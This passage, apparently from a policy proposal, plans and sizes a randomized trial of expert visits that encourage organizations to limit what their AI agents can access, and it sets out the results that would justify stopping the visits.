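| 30% to 40% | About 350 | $350,000 |
| 30% to 35% | About 1,400 | $1.4 million |

The service could visit 160 organizations in a year. Visiting 1,400 would take seven years, and the products would change completely in that time. A trial would therefore have to be small, and it could detect only a large effect. With 160 organizations in each group, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. If visits seemed to raise adoption by four points, the true effect could be anything from a fall of six points to a rise of 14.

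Some firms will refuse the visit, and the trial needs more organizations as a result, because researchers should still count those firms in the group assigned to visits. If a visit raises adoption by 15 points but only two-thirds of firms accept one, the group's average gain is 10 points, and the trial needs 350 organizations per group instead of 160. Comparing visits with letters also requires a larger trial. If letters raise adoption from 30% to 34% and visits raise it to 45%, the trial needs just over 300 organizations per group to detect the difference.

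A sensible size for the main trial would therefore be about 1,000 organizations in three groups. Recruiting them may be harder than visiting them, since the London technology program couldn't find enough firms for a robust evaluation. A pilot with 30 firms would show how many agree to take part and whether an assessor can check the settings in practice. It couldn't show whether the visits work, so nobody should cite its results as evidence either way. A university team with no stake in the service should run the main trial, because Australia's national service was criticized for evaluating its own programs.

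### What would count against the idea

The researchers should decide before the trial which results would be bad enough to stop the visits. The clearest such result would be that visits do no better than letters. With 350 organizations per group, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so if visits and letters did equally well in the trial, a true advantage of ten points or more for visits would be very unlikely. At $1,000 per organization, an advantage too small for the trial to detect would cost at least $14,000 for each additional organization changed, and few funders should pay that for one safeguard.

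The effect of the visits might also fade. If 45% of the visited firms have the safeguard after three months but only 32% do after a year, product updates and forgotten permissions are undoing the advice, and the service would have to keep visiting the same firms. In that case, the money would be better spent on persuading vendors to ship agents that have no access by default.

The visitor should also move on to another problem if the share in the group that gets nothing rises sharply, say from 30% to 60% in a year, because vendors are then probably fixing the first problem themselves.

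Low acceptance would be another reason to stop. If four out of five firms refuse a visit even after their trade association has introduced the service, visitors will mainly reach firms that are already careful.

The worst result would be that visited firms give their agents more access than unvisited firms do. After a friendly expert visits, a manager may feel that the company has dealt with AI safety and then connect the agent to the bank account. Josh Golin had a similar worry about schools that sign a strong privacy agreement. The assessors should therefore record everything the agent can reach, including systems the visitor never discussed.
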